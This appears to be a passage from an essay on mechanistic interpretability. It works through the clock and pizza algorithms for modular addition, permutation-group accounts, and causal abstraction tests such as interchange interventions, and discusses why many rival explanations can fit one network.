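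They wrongly state that the additive rule gives the correct answer to every problem in the training set. If one side has one weight at distance 5 and the other has two weights at distance 4, both sums are 6, but the torques are 5 and 8, so the scale tips. The rule gets 52 of the 625 problems wrong.

A formula that adds the logarithms of weight and distance, instead of the numbers themselves, fits their figures better. A hidden unit could compute this because the input code lets each peg, and each number of weights, contribute its own amount to the unit's total. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying, so this method would get all 625 problems right. The correlations below are absolute values.

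| What a hidden unit adds up | Correlation with the additive rule | Correlation with the difference in torque |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and distance | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Logarithms of weight and distance | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Units 1, 2 and 4, as measured by Dawson and Zimmerman | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The match shows that a correlation of 0.97 with a simple rule is weak evidence that a network follows that rule. It doesn't prove that the units add logarithms, because other scales for weight and distance could give similar correlations. Finding out would require looking at the connection weights.

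The analysis still produced a useful prediction about people. Dawson and Zimmerman clustered the hidden activation vectors and found seven groups of problems, distinguished by which side was heavier and by how much. An older theory by Robert Siegler sorts problems into six types according to whether weight, distance or both differ. The network's groups suggested that people's response times should depend on the difference in torque, whatever the type. Zimmerman had tested this on adults in 1999, and their response times fit the prediction.

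### Addition on a clock face

The best-known case of reading an algorithm out of a network concerns modular addition. One adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to do this with a modulus of 113. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It has one layer and works as follows:

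1. It looks up a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each of the two inputs *a* and *b*.
2. A mechanism called attention combines information from the two lists.
3. A layer of 512 hidden units processes the result.
4. The output layer gives a score to each possible answer from 0 to 112, and the highest score wins.

Training sets the embeddings as well as the other weights. Every number has its own input unit, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

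Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon got these right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network represents each number *a* as a rotation through the angle *wa*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, where 2π is a full turn and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the rotation as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding 113 to *a* adds *k* full turns, which brings the point back to the same place, so numbers with the same remainder when divided by 113 share a point.

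To add *a* and *b*, one makes one turn after the other. Standard trigonometry gives the coordinates of the result:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

To test a possible answer *c*, one turns back through the angle *wc*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

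If *c* is correct, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113. The turns then cancel out, and the cosine is 1, its highest possible value. For any other *c* it is lower. The network does this at a few frequencies and adds the results:

score of *c* = sum, over the frequencies *w*, of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The network gives some frequencies more weight than others, which this formula leaves out.

### Working out 3 + 5 modulo 7

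With a modulus of 7, the answer to 3 + 5 should be 1. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 is therefore at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.901, 0.434), and 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.223, −0.975). The formulas for the sum give:

first coordinate = (−0.901 × −0.223) − (0.434 × −0.975) ≈ 0.62

second coordinate = (0.434 × −0.223) + (−0.901 × −0.975) ≈ 0.78

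This is the point at 51.4 degrees, which stands for 1. The scores of all seven answers at frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are:

| Answer *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
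| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

At frequency 1, the answers 0 and 2 score fairly close to the correct answer, 1, because they are next to it on the circle. At the other frequencies, different answers score close to it, so only the correct answer has a high total score.

With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would barely separate the correct answer, which would score 1, from the best wrong answer, which would score 0.998. Nanda and colleagues found that their network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

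### Testing the account by changing the network

Nanda and colleagues first looked for the pattern the algorithm implies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably present in the embeddings, and the rest of the network used five of them. The score formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

They then changed parts of the network and measured its error, called the loss. The loss is near zero if the network assigns almost all the probability to the correct answers, as this one did, and about 4.7 if it spreads the probability evenly across the 113 answers. Ten patterns in the hidden activity matter to the account, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

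| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units by formulas that each use one frequency | Rises by 3%, with no change in accuracy |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the hidden activity | Falls by 50% |
| Remove those ten patterns and keep the rest | Rises to 5.27, which is worse than guessing |

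Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also made the network clearly worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

These experiments show that the network's answers depend on the patterns in its hidden activity, which a cluster tree does not show. (Work on causal abstraction turns such experiments into formal tests.) On this account, the unexplained 5% of the variation is noise, since the network does better without it.

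The account also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well copies of the network from different stages of training would do with only the five frequencies. This measure started to improve well before accuracy on new pairs did, so the network was already developing the general method while it still relied on stored answers. Its accuracy on new pairs rose later, as training removed the remaining stored answers.

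*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network, again with experiments on the weights, so the method is not limited to transformers.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. It multiplies coordinates of *a* by coordinates of *b*, which attention makes possible. To see what a network would do without attention, they trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with attention fixed to treat all positions alike. Both put the numbers on circles and got the sums right, but only the transformer with normal attention used the clock algorithm.

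The other network used a method called the pizza. It takes the average of the two points, which usually lies inside the circle. At frequency 1, the average for 3 + 5 modulo 7 is (−0.56, −0.27), and the average for 0 + 1, which has the same answer, is (0.81, 0.39). These averages lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. The averages for all pairs that add up to 1 are on this line, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore only has to find the right line. Ignoring the side requires absolute values, which its hidden units can easily compute.

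Zhong and colleagues derive the score that this method gives to an answer:

pizza score of *c* = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the distance of the average from the centre, and it depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. The two methods therefore make different predictions about the correct answer's score, as the four ways of getting 1 modulo 7 show:

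| Sum | Clock score at frequency 1 | Pizza score at frequency 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The pizza method has trouble when the two numbers are nearly opposite. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so the method can't distinguish their sums. Using several frequencies helps. At frequency 2, for example, the score for 2 + 6 modulo 7 is 0.90.

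In the network with fixed attention, the correct answer's score did depend on the difference between *a* and *b*. When Zhong and colleagues reduced its embeddings to one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. So a formula can account for about 75% of the variation in a network's scores even if the network uses a different method, and someone who had thought only of the clock might have been satisfied with that result.

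Berkeley, following Zenon Pylyshyn, calls two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same answers and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. Strongly equivalent systems should also have the same side effects. The clock and pizza networks are only weakly equivalent, and Zhong and colleagues told them apart by a side effect, the dependence on *a* − *b*.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with different amounts of attention. With more attention, the networks switched from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Some networks seemed to use both. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, as did about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. In the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

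None of this refutes what Nanda and colleagues said about their own network, but we can't assume that other networks solve the task the same way, even if they learn it equally well.

### Two accounts of networks that combine permutations

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) looked for a more general algorithm. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of things that one can combine and undo. The 120 permutations of five objects, or ways to rearrange them, form another group. Combining two permutations means doing one and then the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

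Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, describes the elements of a group as matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks look up a matrix for each input, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with each possible answer. The clock is a special case of this algorithm, because in modular addition the matrices describe rotations.

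For the set of matrices that mattered most in their main network, we can describe the comparison without matrices. We apply the two permutations to five objects, then undo the candidate answer. The score is the number of objects that end up where they started, minus one. The correct answer puts all five back, so it scores 4. A wrong answer puts back at most three, because it is impossible to misplace only one object, so it scores at most 2.

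Chughtai and colleagues found two sets of matrices in this network that together explained about 85% of the variation in its scores. Removing the rest of the scores did not increase the loss, but removing the product of the most important matrices from the hidden activity raised it from almost zero to 7.55. Networks trained from other random starting weights often used different sets of matrices or a different number of them. Chughtai and colleagues distinguished strong universality, where all networks learn the same features, from weak universality, where they only follow the same general principles, and found evidence for the weak kind.

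Dashiell Stander and colleagues soon disagreed. They studied networks trained under identical conditions and concluded that these networks work with cosets instead of multiplying matrices, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). A coset is one of the equal-sized classes that a group can be divided into. For example, the permutations that move the first object to third place form a coset, and so do those that move it to fourth place. A network could check which cosets contain the result and choose the permutation that belongs to all of them.

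These accounts are hard to tell apart using the scores. The number of objects that end up where they started is also the number of objects that the candidate and the correct answer send to the same place. Each such agreement means that both permutations belong to the same coset. So a network that counts shared cosets can produce exactly the scores that Chughtai and colleagues took as evidence for matrices. The matrices they recovered from the hidden activity also fit both accounts, because a list of which object goes where is enough to calculate them. The accounts differ on how the network gets from the two inputs to the combined permutation, and only the details of the hidden units can settle that.

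### One abstract algorithm for all the variants

McCracken and colleagues propose that the clock, the pizza and the cosets are versions of one abstract algorithm. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The theorem applies because 91 is 7 × 13. Each remainder picks out a coset, and only one number belongs to both cosets.

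McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use this theorem whenever the modulus has suitable factors. Early results supported this, since the networks tended to use frequencies that divide the modulus. But the networks also used other frequencies, and the hidden units for these worked in much the same way. A prime modulus such as 113 has no suitable factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore replaced cosets with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that are close together on the circle for a given frequency.

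In the table for 3 + 5 modulo 7, for example, the answers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at frequency 1; 1, 4 and 5 at frequency 2; and 1, 3 and 6 at frequency 3. Each of these sets is an approximate coset, and 1 is the only number in all three.

They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies give at least an even chance, for a modulus of 113, that the correct answer outscores every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough.

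To test the proposal, McCracken and colleagues trained ordinary networks and transformers with one to four layers, including networks of the clock and pizza types. When they replaced the activity of the hidden units with simple waves fitted to it, the networks remained accurate across a wide range of training settings. In the later layers of the deeper transformers, they had to add waves that depend directly on *a* + *b*.

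The claim that all these networks use approximate cosets adds little to the finding that their units follow waves. McCracken and colleagues say in their proof that any unit whose activity follows a wave will satisfy the theorem, and their definition allows an approximate coset to contain any number of elements. The claims that could have turned out false are that the units follow waves and that a few frequencies are enough. The second has exceptions, since networks with one hidden layer and no embeddings learn all the possible frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding embeddings or more layers changes this.

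They haven't studied the many groups between modular addition and permutations. Their extension to permutations is still a conjecture, and it relies on the cosets that Stander and colleagues found.

### Is the abstract algorithm a competence theory?

In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place their abstract algorithm at Marr's top level, which concerns what a system computes. This seems too high, because the algorithm restricts how the system computes it. A network that stored all 12,769 answers would compute the same function as the one Nanda and colleagues studied, but the abstract algorithm excludes it because it would not use waves. The algorithm also excludes counting on, and adding first and then subtracting the modulus.

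On the other hand, it covers both the clock and the pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. It therefore fits Clark's definition of a competence model quite well. As Peacocke's level 1.5 requires, it also identifies the information that the networks use, which is roughly where the sum lies on each of a few circles.

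Like the place-value theory, the abstract algorithm predicts errors that the methods it covers share. Suppose damage leaves a network for addition modulo 7 with only frequencies 1 and 2. The highest-scoring wrong answers are next to the correct answer and score 0.40 out of 2. If the network keeps only frequency 2, they are three or four away. A clock network and a pizza network with the same frequencies should make the same errors.

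However, the networks should not make these errors equally often on every sum. The pizza network should do worse when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other, and the abstract algorithm can't predict this because it leaves out the difference between the two methods. The right level of detail depends on which errors one wants to explain. McClamrock's view that a system can have many levels of description fits this case better than a single division between theory and algorithm. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) adds a lower level, noting that many different circuits can implement the same algorithm.

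The theory is also less symbolic than the one McCracken and colleagues started with. In the exact theorem, a number either leaves remainder 3 or it doesn't, whereas a hidden unit in the networks responds strongly to some numbers and more weakly to others nearby. Smolensky might have called the exact theorem a Newtonian approximation to what the networks do. But here the researchers discovered by studying the networks that the theorem was only approximate, and then corrected it.

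### Did the analysts already have the mathematics?

One can object that all of these researchers relied on a theory. Trigonometry, representation theory and the Chinese remainder theorem are all much older than the networks. One reason *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* gives for studying modular addition is that we already have a good idea of what a good solution looks like.

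The networks learned this mathematics from pairs of numbers and correct answers, without any information about circles. Nanda and colleagues analyzed the network's embeddings with the Fourier transform, which can write any list of numbers as a sum of waves. A random list would need all 56 frequencies, but the embeddings needed about six, so the analysis did not create the pattern. Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's colleagues, had noticed the repeating patterns early in the project, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm.

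Knowing some mathematics is also different from having a competence theory of a task. Everyone involved knew what modular addition is, but that only specifies the function to be computed. Chughtai and colleagues say they knew of no earlier description of their algorithm for combining permutations. Their acknowledgements credit Joe Benton and Sam Marks with noticing the connection to representation theory during a conversation, and Marks with the core idea of the algorithm. So they had the general mathematics in advance, but not the theory of how to do the task.

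The objection is more convincing about recognizing an algorithm. The same hidden activity can look like matrix multiplication to someone who knows representation theory and like cosets to someone looking for subgroups. Experiments can correct a wrong guess, as when the clock formula failed for networks without normal attention, but someone still had to think of the pizza algorithm. If no one has the right concept, researchers may have the weights and experimental results for years without recognizing the algorithm.

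The balance scale may be an example. Dawson and Zimmerman compared their hidden units with torque and with a rule that psychologists had proposed two decades earlier, but they did not try logarithms. Logarithms need only school mathematics and would have explained how units that can only add could get all 625 problems right.

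## When is a higher-level account true of a network?

Nanda and colleagues tested the clock explanation by changing parts of their network, which gives better evidence than the correlations supporting the additive rule for the balance scale. Causal abstraction generalizes such experiments into a standard for judging whether a higher-level account is true of a network or merely convenient.

An account of a network names intermediate quantities and specifies how each depends on the others. By this standard, the account is true if the network has parts that correspond to those quantities, and if changing a part affects the network's answer just as changing the corresponding quantity would in the account. Fitting the network's behavior when nobody interferes with it is not enough.

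### Copying part of one run into another

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the standard with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. A person might add the first two and then the third, and perhaps the network does the same. To test this account, a researcher picks a part of the network that might store *a* + *b* and does the following:

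1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity of that part.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activity of that part with the recorded activity.
3. Compare the answer with the one the account predicts.

If the part stores *a* + *b*, it now holds 9 instead of 3, while the rest of the network still has 3 for *c*. The account therefore predicts an output of 12. Without the change, the network would output 6 for (1, 2, 3) and 15 for (4, 5, 6).

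Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The base is the input whose run they change, and the source is the input they copy from.

A single answer of 12 leaves several accounts standing. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so copying any two of them adds 6 to the total. A source such as (4, 7, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What the copied part holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 7, 9) |
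|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 |
| *b* | 9 | 11 |
| *c* | 9 | 12 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 14 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 17 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 20 |

Two invented networks show why the test is necessary. The paired network has one hidden unit for *a* + *b* and another for *c*, while the split network has one for *a* + *b*/2 and another for *b*/2 + *c*. Both networks add their two hidden units, so both always get the right total. But copying the first unit's value from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 9 + 3 = 12 in the paired network and 6.5 + 4 = 10.5 in the split network, so the account is true only of the paired network.

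The formal definition treats the account as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a function for computing each one from others. To link it to a network, a researcher sorts the units into groups that don't overlap, one group for each variable, and may leave some units out. The researcher also needs a translation from each group's activity to a value of its variable. The model is a causal abstraction of the network if the following holds for every input and every change to these groups that has a translation:

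translation of (network after a change) = model after the translated change

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, builds such abstractions from three operations: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one.

If *a*, *b* and *c* are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and 1,000,000 pairs of base and source, so a computer can check every pair. For larger networks, researchers have to test a sample.

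The test is stricter than probing, in which a researcher trains a second model to read some quantity from the hidden activity. A probe, like a cluster tree, can reveal information that the network never uses.

### The accuracy score

Few accounts match a real network perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions in which the network's output matches the account's prediction.

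A network can get all its ordinary answers right and still fail some tests of whether a higher-level account is true of it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a logic network that is correct on all four of its inputs. The account has two intermediate variables, and copying the value of each between the 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 tests. The network's output differs from the account's in six of them, so it scores 26/32, or 81.25%.

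What counts as a good score depends on the task. Guessing scores about 50% on a yes-or-no question with balanced answers, so 80% is less impressive than it would be for a choice among 113 answers.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method in 2021 to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, as with "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A symbolic model had produced the correct labels by working out how each pair of matching phrases is related and combining the results. BERT, an early transformer language model, got 88% of new cases right, while an older kind of recurrent network got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the trained BERT had approximately the structure of part of the symbolic model, and that the recurrent network did not. The symbolic model came before the networks, but nobody had built it into either one.

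### Variables spread over many units

In the paired network, *a* + *b* has a unit to itself, but training seldom produces anything so tidy. Consider a mixed network, where *s* is short for *a* + *b*:

unit 1 = 0.8*s* − 0.6*c*

unit 2 = 0.6*s* + 0.8*c*

answer = 0.2 × unit 1 + 1.4 × unit 2

The units have the values 0.6 and 4.2 for (1, 2, 3), and 3.6 and 10.2 for (4, 5, 6). If we copy *s* from the second run into the first, the account predicts an answer of 12. Copying unit 1 gives 6.6 and copying unit 2 gives 14.4, so neither unit stores *s*. But 0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2 always equals *s*, and 0.8 × unit 2 − 0.6 × unit 1 always equals *c*. If we calculate these two quantities for (1, 2, 3), replace *s* with 9, its value in the second run, and convert back, the units become 5.4 and 7.8, and the answer is 12.

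On a graph with one axis for each unit, this conversion amounts to rotating the axes. In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for learning it, called distributed alignment search. The method makes many interchange interventions and gradually adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the network's answers match the account's predictions as closely as possible. A direction found this way could be the single common cause that Davies's test for tacit knowledge requires, even if no single unit could be.

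They tried the method on a task psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The network receives four objects and must determine whether the first two are the same, whether the last two are the same, and whether those two answers agree. The account has one variable for each of the first two answers. With a learned rotation, the account scored 100%.

It also scored 100% on a second task, where the network classified pairs of sentences that differed in one word. The account had a single variable for the relation between the two words, for example that "dog" entails "mammal". The part of the network that seemed to hold this relation actually held the two words separately. Copying both words has the same effect on the answer as copying the relation between them. Geiger and colleagues could not break the equality network's variables down into separate objects in this way.

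*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) runs into the same difficulty when it tests GPT-2 small on the three-number task. Accounts with a separate variable for each number scored highly in layers 1 to 4, which indicates that the network had not yet added anything there. But the account with a variable for the complete sum scored 100% in every layer, including those four, because copying all of the network's information about the three numbers also copies their sum.

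A perfect score therefore shows that some part of the network plays the role of *a* + *b*, but the network may not have done the addition yet. We can check further by comparing inputs with the same sum. If the part holds only the sum, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 should produce the same activity in it.

### If any mapping is allowed, any account fits

The definition of causal abstraction permits mappings other than rotations between a network's activity and an account's variables. Suppose a network stores its three numbers as the digits of a single hidden unit, so that (1, 2, 3) becomes 123, and its later layers add up the digits. Copying the unit's value from a run on (4, 7, 9) into another run copies all three numbers, so the network outputs 20.

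More complicated mappings can separate the digits. To replace only *a* + *b*, one mapping changes 123 to 473, and the network outputs 14. To replace *b* + *c*, another changes 123 to 179, and the output is 17. To replace *a* + *c*, a third changes 123 to 429, and the output is 15. These outputs match the table, so all three rival accounts pass. But the mappings separated the digits, which the network had not yet done at this point.

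Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, any account of a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- One can list the possible inputs, even if the list is infinite.
- Every layer gives different inputs different hidden activation vectors.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some hidden vector that produces it.
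- The network is large enough for the account's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

This is roughly because each hidden vector then comes from only one input. A mapping can use the vector to identify that input, compute the answer the account predicts, and substitute a vector that produces it.

The split network is an exception because it breaks the second condition. Its hidden units are both 1 for (0, 2, 0) and for (1, 0, 1), although *a* + *b* is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so no mapping can recover *a* + *b* from that layer. Unfortunately, large networks probably lose very little information in this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct.

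Their experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. They used three kinds of mapping: no rotation, a learned rotation, and a non-linear mapping that was itself a neural network. On the equality task, scores with the learned rotation fell sharply in the third layer of a small trained network, but scores with the non-linear mapping were nearly perfect in every layer. The most complicated mapping scored over 80% even when the small network had random, untrained weights.

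They also tested language models from the Pythia family, which come in several sizes, with copies saved at different stages of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The account has one variable for the order of the names, which determines whether the answer is the first name or the second. With a non-linear mapping, the account scored 100% on untrained models of every size. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned the task, but the account could still be made to fit them.

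The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, started to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer mapping scored almost perfectly both before and after this point, so it would have supported the account whatever the model had learned. The scores with a rotation, which is a simpler mapping, rose at roughly the same time as the model's accuracy, so they did reflect the model's learning.

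This is a serious result, but the theorem guarantees only that a mapping exists, not that anyone can find it. On the equality task, an account in which the network merely copies its first object stayed at about 50% with every mapping the researchers tried. The language-model mapping also scored low on sentences with names that were absent from its training data.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

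Too many accounts can fit a network even when the mappings are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive or. With two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, it was small enough for them to list the possible explanations almost exhaustively.

They searched in two ways, one of which started by looking for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections, and they called it perfect if it still gave all the right answers after they removed everything else. They then looked for ways to read each unit in the circuit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each.

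Suppose a hidden unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.4 when one is on, and 0.9 when both are on. The unit computes "or" if we count any activation above 0.25 as "on", but it computes "and" if we set the threshold at 0.65. Both readings fit the activations perfectly, and each leads to further choices in the next layer, so the possible readings multiply.

The other way was to start with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that matched its variables under interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms this way and found 159 ways to match them to the network with a perfect score, some for each algorithm.

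Altogether this gives 45,702 explanations of one tiny network. Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 by the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 by the other method. The researchers also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the final layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

The total includes disagreements that don't matter to someone who wants a competence theory. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but someone who only wants to know how the network solves the task can accept both. The experiment also found different algorithms with perfect scores, and those explanations do conflict.

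The task may also have allowed unusually many explanations, since exclusive or has only four combinations of inputs. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four functions. A richer task can therefore rule out some explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that only one remains.

### More interventions remove some of the rivals

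*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows a problem and a fix in an even smaller network. An input *X* is 0 or 1. Units *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is on if either unit is on. A circuit containing only *A* reproduces every output, and so does one containing only *B*. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them because they are the same size.

Changing one unit at a time does help. If *X* is 1 and a researcher turns *A* off, *B* keeps the full network's output on. The circuit with only *A* wrongly predicts that the output will go off. Turning *B* off refutes the circuit with only *B* in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result.

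Each small circuit left out something that matters when the other unit fails. Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for their own problem. A full causal abstraction must account for the whole network, so anyone who leaves out a part should have to show that leaving it out makes no difference.

Researchers have since found the same ambiguity in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

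These circuits are rivals only if they do different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices an analyst has to make, and its circuits were not interchangeable. These findings are compatible because the two studies varied different things. One higher-level account can cover all the interchangeable circuits, just as one description of NETtalk's clusters covered many sets of weights. An account is more doubtful if the analyst's choices change what the circuit does.

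### Limits on the mapping

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem Sutter and colleagues raised remains even if we allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In its example, an English language model correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A rotation can still use a direction that combines this unit with the direction that controls the verb. Copying the value along this combined direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man may then change "is" to "are", which would make the model appear to choose verbs by gender.

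The same trick works in the three-number task. Suppose unit 1 holds the total and determines the answer, while unit 2 holds *a* + *b* − *c* and has no outgoing connections. The average of the two units is *a* + *b*, and half the difference between them is *c*. For (1, 2, 3) the units are 6 and 0, so their average is 3. For (4, 5, 6) they are 15 and 3, so their average is 9. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but change the average from 3 to 9 and keep the difference the same, the units become 12 and 6, and the network answers 12.

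This account would score 100% on every pair of inputs, using only a rotation. But the network does not get its answer at this stage by adding *c* to a stored *a* + *b*. Removing unit 2 would make the test impossible to pass, but it would not change any of the network's ordinary answers. A researcher can therefore catch such cases by removing each direction the mapping relies on and checking whether the network's ordinary answers get worse.

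The 2026 paper also reports finding such spurious features in practice, in trained language models tested on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings slightly more flexible than rotations. Sutter and colleagues conclude that a high score is necessary for a true account but not sufficient.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three partial safeguards against contrived mappings. The parts assigned to different variables should not overlap. Tests should penalize an account that ignores a real causal influence. Researchers should also change several variables at once, since this can reveal interactions that single changes miss. According to the paper, even all three together don't rule out contrived mappings.

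### Prediction on new inputs, and simplicity

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply to the theorem by separating whether a network implements an algorithm from whether the algorithm explains what the network does. They are willing to accept that, if there are no limits on the mapping, a network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense. Such a mapping would let someone control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But most of these algorithms explain very little, because they give no guidance about untested cases.

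Their example is a child who can do the equality task with shapes and faces. If she really judges each pair and then compares the judgements, she should also be able to do it with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she fails, the account is wrong or applies only to faces. No such prediction follows from a contrived mapping, because it doesn't specify how to treat an arrow.

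The mapping that failed on unfamiliar names shows how this works as a test. It scored perfectly on the names it was trained with, so a researcher who tested only those would have accepted the account. Geiger and colleagues cite some positive evidence from Huang and colleagues, who located an account's variables in language models using only linear mappings. These variables helped predict how the models would do on altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

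Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard than a general rule about mappings, but it can't settle every case. The three-number network with an idle second unit would pass on every possible input. It also matters how different the new inputs are. Sutter and colleagues note that their non-linear mappings often generalized to new test cases of the same kind, even though they failed on new names.

Simplicity is harder to use as a criterion. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler circuits did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an account. Researchers also have no agreed way to weigh a simple mapping against a high score. Probing researchers argued for years about how complex a probe may be, and according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled the question.

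Geiger and colleagues give a reason to expect simple algorithms in networks that generalize well. A network that learns from limited examples has to find regularities that hold beyond those examples, and short descriptions of a task tend to capture the same regularities. It is therefore reasonable to try simpler accounts first.

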